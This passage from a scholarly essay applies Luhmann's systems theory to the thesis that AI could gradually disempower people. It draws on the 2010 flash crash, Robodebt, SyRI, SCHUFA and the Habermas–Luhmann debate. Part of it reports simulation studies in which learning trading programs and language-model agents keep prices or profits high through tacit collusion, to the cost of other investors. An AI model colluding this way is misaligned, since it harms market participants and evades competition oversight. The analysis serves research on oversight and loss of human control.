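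The second version needs twenty times as many reviewers, so the bank has a strong reason to look for a way round it. Instead of rejecting people, it might offer them loans on terms that nobody would accept. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more a restriction costs, the greater the incentive to evade it. They propose compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, but they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. A country that adopts them alone may also fall behind countries that don't. Scharpf saw the same difficulty in economic policy, and Kulveit and colleagues reach the same remedy, rules that cover all the competitors.

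Help from one system can also weaken people's position in another, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes over most jobs and the government pays every household an income from a tax on AI profits. Households can buy coffee again, so the economy still responds to what they want. But the government no longer needs their taxes, and they cannot live without its payments. Their influence as customers now depends on how well they can control the government as voters. If they can vote it out, the arrangement may work for a long time. But a government that can survive without its citizens' cooperation has less to lose by restricting their votes.

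Sahoo (2026) is more pessimistic in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that institutions with fast software come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay. They use it less, lose the staff who were good at it, and then find it even less useful. In Sahoo's simulations, people's capacity to contest decisions falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and should not be used as a forecast. But the mechanism is plausible, since a tribunal that had not heard a case in person for ten years would struggle to start again.

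Sahoo recommends deliberate inefficiency, including protected budgets for long-term work and decisions reserved for people. Another proposal is to build barriers between systems, for example by limiting what companies may spend on political speech. This proposal is compatible with Luhmann's theory, even though he thought that function systems were already closed. Closure means that a donation cannot count as a vote, but money can still "irritate" politics, in Luhmann's term, and a limit on donations reduces how often it does.

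Politics and law can restore some of people's influence in other systems, but only while people still control politics and law, and the cost of doing so rises with competition. This surviving premise makes the restated claim a reasonable worry, but it no longer makes a loss of influence inevitable.

### Where Luhmann and *Gradual Disempowerment* part

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens for the idea that human action shapes the large systems that in turn shape human lives, but they do not cite Luhmann. Sahoo, who builds on their work, calls the way trouble spreads between systems "structural coupling", also without referring to Luhmann. Any comparison between their work and Luhmann's theory is therefore an inference.

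The two accounts agree on a good deal. Neither depends on anyone intending harm, because people who follow the incentives of their own firm or office can together bring about a result that none of them wanted. Luhmann saw nothing in the relations between societal systems that protects human beings, and Kulveit and colleagues likewise call those relations "agnostic to human values". They also warn that each AI system could do what its operator asked while society drifted away from what people want. Luhmann would have recognised this from organisations whose officials are conscientious but whose overall results nobody wanted.

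Kulveit and colleagues hold that societal systems are at present "fairly aligned" with what people want, whereas Luhmann never granted that function systems serve people by design. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Kulveit and colleagues regard the alignment as a by-product of the systems' dependence on people, and as neither complete nor necessarily just. But Luhmann's theory also gives reasons to doubt that a system could satisfy "what people want" more or less well. The economy registers a wish only if somebody can pay for it, and politics registers it if it affects support for the government or the opposition, so a hungry person without money or papers hardly appears in either.

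In his writing on exclusion, Luhmann claimed, with some exaggeration, that function systems could already do without the inhabitants of some favelas. To the extent that he was right, these people have long been in the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear for everyone. Their case suggests looking at who already has little influence, instead of treating disempowerment as wholly in the future.

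Luhmann's doubts also affect measurement. Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture shapes what people want and that there is often no outside standard for judging how well a system serves them. Their proposed indicators avoid much of this problem. They include AI's share of national output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of widely read or watched content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. These measure how far systems depend on people and how well people can understand those systems, so they fit the restated claim better than they fit the claim that systems satisfy human wishes.

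*Gradual Disempowerment* explains better than Luhmann's theory why function systems would come to need fewer people. A firm whose staff check every decision may lose customers to a firm that lets AI decide, and a state that keeps slow human procedures may fall behind its rivals. Luhmann's theory explains why a function system would not resist such a change on people's behalf, but it doesn't explain what would start the change.

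Luhmann's theory is more useful for explaining how losses in one system spread to others. Kulveit and colleagues write that economic power can buy policy and shape culture, citing the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising. For Luhmann, money is not a valid political argument and affects politics only through something that counts there, such as a campaign that wins votes. A rich AI company could finance a campaign against regulation and still lose. This is a reason to expect that disempowerment would spread unevenly and that some attempts to extend it would fail. But the separation between systems is a weak safeguard. The 2008 banking crisis affected schools and courts that had no part in causing it.

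### Whether AI could blur the boundaries between systems

Everything so far assumes that law, the economy and politics remain separate. In *Algorithmic Differentiation of Society*, Tække (2022) expects a larger change, in which function systems survive but no longer determine how society divides. He starts from Luhmann's observation that ranked societies had writing and that function systems needed printing to develop fully. Luhmann thought new media triggered changes in how society divides without determining them, and he did not rule out further forms of differentiation. Tække thinks digital media are now triggering a new form, which he calls algorithmic.

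Tække's main reason is that organisations in every function system use the same kind of technology to predict and guide what people do. Algorithms may also replace the theories by which a system reflects on its own work. For example, teachers once used the language of pedagogy to discuss whether a lesson had gone well, but now they may get statistics from a program instead. Part of Tække's evidence comes from the education researcher Ben Williamson, who studied data systems in English-speaking countries. Scientists, technology companies, investors and politicians developed these systems together, and Tække thinks the borders between their fields are weakening. He compares this with the ties between the American military, industry and science during the Cold War.

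The comparison does not show that systems have merged. In the school example, the scientists gained funding and reputation, the companies gained business, and the politicians hoped for re-election. Each group took something different from the same project, as lawyers and accountants do from the same contract. This is what Luhmann meant by structural coupling. Sharing a tool does not make its users alike either, since courts and shops have both used writing for centuries and remain different.

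Tække's forecast is more convincing for programmes than for codes. AI could make the rules of different systems more alike. In an invented example, a lender, a landlord and an employer each turn away one suitable applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three turn away only one suitable person in a thousand. If they use the same model and it misjudges the same people each time, all three turn away the same one in ten. The codes remain distinct, because the lender still asks who will repay and the employer who will do good work, but this hardly matters to a person all three turn away.

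Luhmann observed that among the excluded, one rejection leads to the next. A shared model could extend this pattern to people with identity papers, schooling and a bank account. Tække wrote before language models came into general use, and they strengthen this part of his case, since one model can mark an essay, assess a loan and draft a statute. But his conclusion that algorithmic differentiation has already overtaken functional differentiation goes well beyond his examples. To support it, he would have to show that courts no longer decide by legal criteria, or laboratories by scientific ones.

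### Whether the suppliers of AI could become a centre

Tække also expects a new centre, which he describes in two ways. In one passage it consists of five companies, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which influence who can take part in what and earn their money from the people on the periphery. In another, AI itself is the centre, and no single person sets its goals. If a few companies direct the other systems, those systems still depend on people, though on fewer than before. If nobody directs them, the restated claim is much closer to the truth.

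Luhmann denied that a controlling centre could exist in modern society. His followers could point out that courts have long relied on a few electricity companies without taking instructions from them. A model supplier differs from an electricity company because its product contributes to decisions. If a supplier retrained a model to count employment gaps less heavily, the lenders, landlords and recruiters using it would rate thousands of people more favourably the next day, without having changed any of their own rules.

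That is a great deal of influence, but it is less than Luhmann meant by steering. The lender may raise the score it requires after more borrowers default, while the recruiter is pleased with the new staff and changes nothing. The supplier has irritated many systems at once, and each responds in its own way. Scharpf would probably reply that the supplier can learn from these responses and adjust the model again, and that steering seldom works better than that.

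A supplier can also become dominant in Jessop's sense without directing anybody. If it withdraws an old model, every hospital, court and ministry that relied on that model has to test a replacement by the same date, while the supplier adapts to none of them. Competition limits this dominance as long as customers can switch. Law also limits it, since the European Commission can ask a supplier to restrict or withdraw a model.

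These limits work less well if the people who apply them use the same AI product. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. They also warn that officials may need more AI to review AI decisions. If a rent tribunal, its appeal court and their supervising ministry all use one supplier's model, a mistake about deposits could pass through all three unnoticed. The appeal court would be more likely to find it if it used another supplier's model or read a sample of the cases without one.

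## Evidence from automated markets, courts and public agencies

Stock exchanges, courts and welfare offices handed work to software years before language models came into general use. Some of these systems failed badly enough to lead to official reports and court judgments, which record what the software did, who noticed the failure and how long it took to correct. The evidence on AI itself is newer and comes mostly from experiments where researchers let programs trade with one another.

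### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading played a large part in this "flash crash", but AI did not. The program that set it off followed one fixed rule.

An investment fund wanted to protect its shares against falling prices by selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The fund had made a sale of this size within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. This time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund chose an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took only about 20 minutes.

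The rule ignored the fact that volume can rise without any new buyers. The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. When too few other investors wanted the contracts, these programs began selling them to one another. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect in their report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If the traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, although nobody new wants to buy. The real algorithm also sold faster as the market got worse. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The fall spread to ordinary shares, and the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing a trillion dollars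 in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the exchange's software stopped the fall by pausing trading in the E-Mini for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Buyers then returned, and the fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. Some individual shares were still in trouble, and a few sold for a cent. That evening the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

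For a few minutes, trades had led to further trades with hardly any human judgement in between. The automatic pause that first corrected this also needed none at that moment, although people at the exchange had written it into the software beforehand. The political and legal response came later. Regulators published preliminary findings after twelve days and their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), after almost five months. In the meantime, they had begun to test automatic pauses for individual shares.

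Daly's *The Telltale Trade*, a commentary on the report, attributes the crash to an ill-timed trade that could have happened to anyone, rather than to a fault in the system. But the same fund had sold as many contracts before without causing a crash. Traders were more nervous on 6 May because of the European debt crisis, and the new algorithm and the other programs reacted to one another. Better judgement by one trader would have prevented this crash, but automatic pauses also protect against the next trader's mistake.

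### Trading programs that learn to hold back

The fund's algorithm could not learn. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied whether programs that can learn would form a cartel without communicating. In a cartel, competitors restrain themselves to share the profit that a monopolist would make. Each member can earn more by cheating, so a cartel normally depends on the threat of punishment.

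In a simplified example, two traders know that an asset is worth 12 euros more than everyone else expects, and each unit either of them buys raises the price for both by 1 euro.

| Units the two traders buy | Rise in price | First trader earns | Second trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (competition) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 (cartel) | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 (the first cheats) | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

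Cheating earns the first trader an extra 2.25 once. If the second trader responds by buying 4 units in each of the next two rounds, the best the first can do is buy 4 as well and earn 16 per round instead of 18. The first trader then loses 4 over the two rounds, which is more than it gained by cheating.

Dou and colleagues let two programs trade in a simulated market, together with traders who bought and sold at random and a dealer who set the price. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program kept a score for every possible order in every situation, adjusted the scores according to its profits, and tried fewer random orders over time. The programs could not send each other messages, and each received only the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations, each until neither program had changed its strategy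 for a million rounds.

When there was little random trading, the programs' profits were about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, or roughly 10 per cent above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers disturbed the price with an unexpected outside order. The programs ignored a small disturbance. After a larger one, they traded aggressively for about two rounds and then became restrained again, as if punishing a cheat. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

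With a lot of random trading, each program could no longer tell from the price whether the other had cheated, but profits stayed high for a different reason. A large order can lose a great deal if random traders happen to push the price the same way. The program then gives large orders a bad score and stops placing them, so the score is never corrected. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order, and the new results soon correct the score. Both programs therefore drift towards small orders, which keeps profits high for both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", but it still makes trading harder for other investors and makes prices a poorer guide to what assets are worth.

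Competition law mainly looks for communication or a shared intention, so it hardly covers either case. The commentator Aaron Brown objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that collusion means a secret agreement and that there was none. He has a point about the word, but the other investors are worse off whatever it is called. Luhmann's theory also gives a reason for caution about calling this power, though applying it here is an inference. The punishments resemble an avoidance alternative, since both programs earn less during them. But neither program tells the other anything, and a price movement is perceived rather than communicated, so this is not yet power in his sense.

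Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test for whether such a threat exists. They copy a running market with all its programs, force one program in the copy to cheat for a single round, and compare its rival's behaviour with that in the original. Among Q-learning programs that set prices for goods, the rival punished cheating by cutting its price 1.3 times as much as the cheat had, and cheating lost money. In trading, Q-learning programs came 86 per cent of the way to a cartel, yet the rival did not react and cheating was profitable. Even with little random trading, the rival reacted too weakly to deter cheating. These results cast some doubt on how general the punishments found by Dou and colleagues are. The difference may arise because Dou and colleagues' simulated market contained many investors who ignore news, which they say punishment requires.

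Tran and Yu also tested language models. Of nine that set prices without special training, only one punished cheating, and most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one. A small model trained further against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish. When trained against a rival that undercut it, the model learned in four of nine runs to match the cuts. Paired with copies of themselves, both versions earned the same cartel profits, and they differed only in the test with forced cheating.

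This difference matters to regulators, since a ban on retaliation would not affect programs that keep prices high because their estimates of the market are wrong. But a regulator could run the test only with working copies of the programs, which companies have little reason to hand over.

Other experiments gave more mixed results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with one language model and 57 per cent with another. Differences between agents usually weakened this effect, although a large model and a small one sometimes settled into the roles of leader and follower. If this pattern holds, collusion is a greater risk in a market where every firm rents the same model than in one with several suppliers. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model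 agents came less close to the competitive outcome than markets of people, so collusion is not the only risk. All these results come from simulations. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) treats both flash crashes and silent collusion among such agents as plausible risks.

### Markou's argument against the "legal singularity"

In law, the most direct application of Luhmann's theory is *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026) by the legal scholar Christopher Markou. It criticises *The Legal Singularity* (2023) by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie. Aidid and Alarie expect that computers will eventually give a just and immediate answer to practically any legal question. People would know in advance what the law requires of them, and judges would keep their posts but work with ever better predictions. As evidence that this is feasible, Aidid and Alarie cite their own models, which predict the outcome of certain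 American tax cases with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

Markou does not argue that software must fail at this. He argues that success would replace law with something else, through four changes that he thinks have already begun:

- **Selection moves upstream.** Before an official opens a file, software has already decided which facts about the applicant count.
- **Prediction comes before judgment.** People act on a risk score, so disputes that would once have reached a court never arise.
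- **Technical interfaces stand between law and the rest of society.** A claim that does not fit the form's categories cannot enter the legal system.
- **Time shrinks.** Software detects a breach, decides on it and imposes the penalty in one step, which leaves no moment for an objection.

In his view, the same changes move discretion to the people who choose the data and set the thresholds. Appeals seldom reach these people, and the firms that employ them may have won their contracts in a tender that few voters heard of. Markou thinks private platforms have gone furthest. The marketplace that closed Anna's account, for example, could detect her lower prices, judge them and punish her without involving anyone else.

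Markou's claim that the result would be "no longer law" rests on Luhmann's distinction between two kinds of expectation. We revise a weather forecast that turns out to be wrong, but when somebody steals a bicycle we keep the rule against theft and call the act illegal. Courts need time to uphold rules in this way, because they hear objections, give reasons and occasionally change the rule. A system that constantly updates its predictions treats legal expectations like forecasts. Markou calls the time and effort that law requires "structured friction" and regards it as part of law itself rather than a burden on it.

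New precedents are the strongest point in favour of this argument. Suppose a country's highest court rules that landlords may not keep a deposit to pay for ordinary wear. A lawyer knows the next morning that 5,000 older judgments no longer count. A statistical model trained on those judgments and the new one will keep predicting that the landlord wins until somebody intervenes. The argument is weaker against current language models, which can read the new ruling together with the question, but they still rely on someone to notice that the ruling matters.

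The best reply from Aidid and Alarie's side is that existing law already fails many people. A tenant will not pay a lawyer 1,500 euros or wait two years for a judgment to recover a deposit of 900 euros. Uncertainty helps the landlord, who can wait. Aidid and Alarie say that critics who praise legal reasoning as experimentation forget the litigants whose liberty or property is at stake. Such friction does not keep the law open to the tenant's objections, because she never gets to make them.

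Markou concedes that courts are expensive, slow and unequally accessible, and that this does harm. He answers that people have even less access to the contracts and design decisions behind legal software. This is true, but access to those decisions is different from access to a court. A tenant who wants her deposit back may not care who wrote the program, as long as it is usually right and she can challenge its mistakes. His answer is stronger for people whose circumstances the program handles badly, such as a tenant who paid her deposit in cash.

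Markou also needs more than Luhmann's theory to show that the result would no longer be law. He accepts that the code legal/illegal would go on operating and that legal decisions would still connect to one another, which is most of what Luhmann required. Luhmann also required law to maintain expectations after people violate them, and software could support this if its answers remained open to appeal. Legal systems already differ greatly in speed, and the fast ones still count as law. The phrase "no longer law" therefore fits an extreme case in which nobody can contest anything. Markou's more practical proposals do not depend on the claim that law would end. One is a right to have a different system, run by a different body, review an automated decision, because repeating the same calculation is not an appeal.

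A judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis with the help of a risk score from a program called COMPAS, whose maker kept the method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed such scores but ruled that they must not determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about their limits. Markou worries that a judge who departs from the score now has more to explain than one who follows it, and the warnings do little to change that.

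### Robodebt, SyRI and SCHUFA

Markou argues that courts can correct individual decisions but can hardly influence the design of the software behind them. He mentions three public cases that can be used to check this claim, but does not analyse them in detail.

From 2016, the Australian government looked for people it had overpaid through a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt". The scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two did not match, software often used simple averaging rather than AI, dividing the yearly figure by 26 and assuming that the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

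A woman might have earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then spent 13 fortnights unemployed and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would have counted 1,000 dollars of income in each of those fortnights. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100, it would have calculated an overpayment of 450 dollars a fortnight, or 5,850 dollars in all, although she owed nothing.

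Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers. Now recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. Checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government wrongly demanded at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and collected about 751 million.

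Recipients complained early, and in 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, objected to the head of her department. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients could not rely on them. In Luhmann's terms, each ruling was a legal decision that later decisions hardly connected to. The government gave up the method only in November 2019, when it conceded in a Federal Court test case that the debt was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission reported that, before the scheme began, government lawyers had warned that it would need a change in the law.

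The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people whose records seemed suspicious. Officials then decided whether to investigate. Authorities used it in a few places, mainly poorer neighbourhoods. Civil-rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and on 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The state had refused to disclose how the system selected people, so neither the people flagged nor the judges could check whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

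SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans. When a woman whom a lender had turned down asked how it had calculated her score, the agency treated the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. On this view, the restriction in European data protection law on decisions based solely on automated processing applied to neither the agency nor the lender. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a loan officer signs the rejection.

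These judgments count against the stronger version of Markou's claim. The court in The Hague struck down the legal basis of the whole system, the European court ruled that the calculation itself can count as the decision, and the Australian test case ended a method of raising debts as well as the debt in dispute. But no judge decided which data a better system should use. The rulings support a narrower version of the claim, in which courts can reject a design or demand an explanation of it, but ministries and companies choose the next one. The rulings also came late, more than three years after Robodebt began in one case and about five years after the borrower first complained in another.

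### How often people overrule the software

In Robodebt, automation largely removed the official who checked a debt. With SyRI and SCHUFA, an official or loan officer still took the final step, but the software had already narrowed the choice. Whether that person protects people depends on how often they disagree with the software and whether they do so in the right cases.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that predated language models to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to official figures that the civil-rights foundation Panoptykon published. Poland's constitutional court found fault with the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government then abandoned it.

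Judges in Kentucky reacted differently. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score before deciding whether a defendant had to pay bail. The economist Megan Stevenson found that judges at first released more people without bail, but that most of this effect faded as they returned to their old habits. Clerks with little time and a supervisor to answer to may find it safest to agree with a program, whereas judges have more independence and can ignore it. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two places that differ in many ways cannot prove it.

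A low rate of disagreement is also ambiguous. The Polish clerks might have changed few results because the program was usually right, because they had no time, or because they had to justify changes but not acceptances. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to a reviewer's work. If a reviewer changes 1 per cent of all recommendations but catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the program is good and she is a good safeguard. If she catches only two, her review is almost no safeguard.

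### From single cases to a trend

Corrections took anywhere from five seconds in Chicago to several years in the Australian and European cases. Courts are slower than exchanges, but that is only part of the reason. Everyone trading on 6 May saw the same price fall at the same moment, and most of them were losing money. Each Robodebt letter went to one address, and its recipient could easily believe that the mistake was her own. Lawyers, journalists and campaigners had to turn thousands of these letters into one case. Automated errors that harm scattered people with little money are therefore likely to last longest, and AI could prolong them if its explanations sound more convincing than a letter stating a sum.

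In each public case, people outside the system concerned could still intervene, which contradicts any claim that automation has already put law or administration beyond their reach. But these cases are a biased sample, because they are famous only where somebody noticed the problem and won in court or forced an inquiry. The sample omits automated schemes that harm people without reaching a court, as well as those that work well, so we cannot calculate from it how often automation escapes correction.

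The cases also do not form a series over time, because they involve different systems and settings. The flash crash and Robodebt involved fixed rules, SyRI and SCHUFA used risk profiles and scores, and the language-model traders exist in laboratories. To find a trend, researchers would have to track the same measures in the same institutions every year. These could include the share of decisions that a person examines, the minutes spent on each, the share of planted errors caught, and the time from a complaint to a change in the software. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes indicators of this kind for whole societies. A single benefits agency or court would be an easier place to start, because it already keeps most of the records.

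## Losing control when nobody gains it

In the Robodebt scheme, benefit recipients lost money and the Australian government collected it. The flash crash also had losers, but no comparable winner. For a few minutes the fund, the trading firms and the exchange all had less influence on prices than usual, and nobody had more. Some firms may have made money that afternoon, but none of them controlled the market. People who fear that AI will take control away from humanity usually ask who or what will have it afterwards. Luhmann's rejection of the constant-sum view of power allows for the possibility that humanity could lose control without anyone or anything gaining it.

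### Three ways to lose power

An invented harbour shows what such a loss could look like. The harbour office gives arriving ships 50 orders a day, such as to wait outside the breakwater until noon. A captain who disobeys is banned from docking for a month. The office would rather not impose a ban, because an empty berth earns nothing, but the captains want to avoid one much more, so nearly all of them obey. By Luhmann's 1975 definition, the office has power over them.

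Someone else can take over this power. A ministry in the capital may start giving the 50 orders itself. Or the office may install an AI system to decide which ships wait and when to waive a ban, and eventually nobody at the office looks at its decisions. If the captains treat these as the system's decisions and comply to avoid the ban, the AI system holds the power the office has lost.

Money can also replace power. Suppose the office auctions docking times instead. A shipping line that wants to unload at nine pays 4,000 euros, and its competitors arrive later because they bid less. The ships still come in one after another, but nobody has ordered anybody to wait. The office has lost the power to let a ship carrying medicine go first, and would now have to outbid the others to do so.

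Finally, power can disappear because nobody needs to give commands. For example, ships may steer themselves while the port's software sets each ship's speed so that it arrives when a berth is free. The ships cannot refuse, just as the program that replaced the ministry's clerks could not. Power can also disappear because commands no longer reach anyone. The office may go on sending notices while the shipping lines' programs arrange arrival times among themselves. The ban is still in the port's rules, but there are no captains left to fear it.

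An observer who counts obeyed orders finds 50 a day coming from the ministry or the AI system if either has taken over from the office, and none after the auction or the arrival of self-steering ships. By this count, the constant-sum view can describe only the takeover, because only then does somebody gain what the office has lost.

### Who profits

A defender of the constant-sum view could reply that power should not be measured by counting obeyed orders. The auction favours shipping lines with plenty of money. Owners of ships that steer themselves do not have to pay crews or risk their strikes. The seller and the buyer of the software both expected to gain. Someone usually profits when others lose control, and those who profit have good reason to attribute the change to impersonal systems, because this helps them stay out of sight. That adds to Guzzini's worry that nobody will have to answer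 for what happens.

This defence works well where power disappears because nobody needs to command. The shipowner gains power by Weber's definition, as the minister did when she replaced her clerks, and his gain matches the crew's lost chance to refuse. Looking for those who profit is also useful in practice, because they are likely to oppose a return to the old arrangement and a government can tax them.

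But people can profit from a change that they don't control. If one shipping line dismisses its crews and cuts its prices, the others have to follow or lose their customers, and the first line soon loses its advantage. Freight is then cheaper and the crews have gone, but no single owner could bring them back. Gunther Teubner's *A Constitutional Moment?* (2011) describes the same pattern in the years before the banking crisis of 2008. It remarks that Josef Ackermann, who headed Deutsche Bank, was clearly no addict, although the bank urgently needed detoxification. Bankers who resisted the rush for growth still had to go along with it to a great extent or drop out. Many people who made money in 2007 could not have stopped the boom.

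One way to test the defence in a given case is to ask whether the result would have changed if the supposed winner had acted differently. The marketplace that moved Anna's lamps to the ninth page could have left them on the first, so in that case there was a winner. A shipowner could have kept his crew, but the other crews would have disappeared anyway.

The legal scholars Golia and Teubner argue in *Societal Constitutionalism* that lawyers tend to miss harm without a culprit. Courts that protect fundamental rights between private parties have succeeded best in labour law, where the employee faces an identifiable employer. Other violations come from what they call "anonymous matrices", processes that harm people although nobody exercises power over them in the strict sense. Their examples are global warming and the violence that the internet unleashes. Global warming fits poorly, because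 some companies have emitted far more than others and campaigned against limits. A harm should be called anonymous only after an investigation, and the constant-sum view is a good reason to investigate.

### What people could lose if they never steered society

Luhmann's theory makes it hard to say what people stand to lose to AI. If they have never steered society, AI cannot take that control away from them.

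People can lose the ability to "irritate" society's parts, Luhmann's term for prompting a system to respond without controlling how it responds. When a captain radioed the port office that the fog was thicker than forecast, the officer on duty sometimes changed the order. The captain did not control the port, because the office decided what to do with his message. In the same way, a strike can change a company's plans and a lawsuit can change a ministry's, without giving the strikers or the plaintiff control of either.

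This ability can shrink without anyone else gaining it. Suppose 30 of every 100 objections from captains used to change an order. The new software records all 100, but only two change an order. The captains have lost 28 chances in every 100 to affect what the port does, and nobody else's objections count for more. Markou sees a similar change in law, where software that settles the facts in advance leaves fewer and narrower channels for irritating the legal system.

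If Scharpf is right, people have more to lose. In his view, governments and other organisations sometimes reached the goals they set, as with unleaded petrol. If software takes over their work and nobody can redirect it, people lose a real ability to steer parts of society, though they could never steer the whole.

Luhmann's theory can describe the captains' loss, but it gives little reason to regret it. Thornhill explains that, for Luhmann, modern law and politics gain their legitimacy partly by detaching themselves from ideas about what human beings need. Luhmann even thought that discussing whether a political order is legitimate tends to weaken its legitimacy. His theory therefore doesn't support the argument that the port should listen to captains because they are human. It does suggest that a port without irritations learns less about its surroundings. This is a reason to listen to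 captains while they notice things the sensors miss, but it weakens as the sensors improve.

### Habermas's objection

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had pressed Luhmann on this point since their long dispute began with an exchange published in 1971 as *Theorie der Gesellschaft oder Sozialtechnologie* ("Theory of Society or Social Technology"). Habermas objected that Luhmann asked how systems cope with a complex environment and treated truth and justification as means to that end. Whether a port should serve the town or the shipowners then looks like a technical problem for experts, although Habermas held that the people affected should discuss it. He thought such a theory suited administrators who would rather not debate their aims in public.

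In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas distinguished two ways of coordinating what people do. They can try to reach an understanding, in which case anyone may ask for reasons and the answer has to convince, or they can rely on money and power, which work without convincing anybody. A customer does not have to persuade the baker that she deserves a loaf. Habermas accepted the second way in the economy and in public administration, because a modern society could not organise all its production by discussion.

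Habermas argued that money and power do damage when they invade the lifeworld, the shared background of convictions, loyalties and skills that people draw on when they talk to one another. Families, friendships, schools and public debate depend on it. A school can buy textbooks and punish truancy, but it cannot buy or command a pupil's understanding of why a proof works. He called this invasion the "colonisation" of the lifeworld. One of his examples was the welfare state. A family in difficulty receives money it needs, but first an official has to fit its troubles into the categories of a statute, and the family may come to see itself in the same terms.

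A German case shows what such an invasion can look like. A bank asked a 21-year-old woman with hardly any income to guarantee her father's loan of 100,000 marks, and she signed. When he could not pay, the bank demanded the money from her. In 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that civil courts must examine such contracts if one side is much weaker than the other. Teubner thought the ruling protected more than the daughter's freedom to bargain. In his view, the bank had brought economic calculation into the solidarity between parents and children, and the law should protect the family as an institution.

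Colonisation can take something from people without giving it to anyone else. If parents and teachers begin to settle every quarrel through lawyers, they lose the habit of talking things through, and the lawyers do not acquire it. Here a medium replaces understanding, whereas at the harbour it replaced power, but in neither case does a new person take command.

### Luhmann's reply

Luhmann answered in the 1971 volume that a discussion is a social system too, with limits. Only one person can speak at a time and only about one subject, so every discussion leaves out most of what its participants might say. He thought discussion could not serve as the standard for a whole society. He also denied that language aims at agreement. People can reject a statement as easily as accept it, and conflict is as much a form of communication as consensus. Thornhill adds that Habermas can derive legitimate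 law from discourse only because he assumes from the start that discourse tends towards rules everyone could accept.

Luhmann also denied that everyday life is a separate territory that money and power could invade. It goes on in banks and ministries too, and in 1975 he had described power as rooted in the life-world. Parents, for example, threatened their children long before welfare offices existed. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made a related objection in 1985, pointing out that households have long depended on men's control of money and women's unpaid work. Habermas's picture of the family as a place of understanding therefore leaves out much of what happens there.

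This reply weakens the image of colonisation, but it does not answer Habermas's claim that some tasks fail when money or power takes them over. Luhmann himself held that no medium can ensure a change in pupils' minds, so the two agreed on this point more than their vocabulary suggests. Habermas's claim is also compatible with power in households, because it requires only that raising a child takes something that neither payments nor threats can supply.

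Habermas also attacked Luhmann's separation of minds from communication. In *Communicative competencies and the structuration of expectations*, Leydesdorff reports Habermas's complaint that the theory divides language between two systems, although language spans both. In Luhmann's account, two people who talk only learn to predict each other; they do not come to understand each other better. Leydesdorff proposes a compromise in which language gives minds and communication some access to each other. People can discover that they had misunderstood something, and by asking why, they can improve the communication or make it worse. If Leydesdorff is right, a good argument does more than irritate a system from outside.

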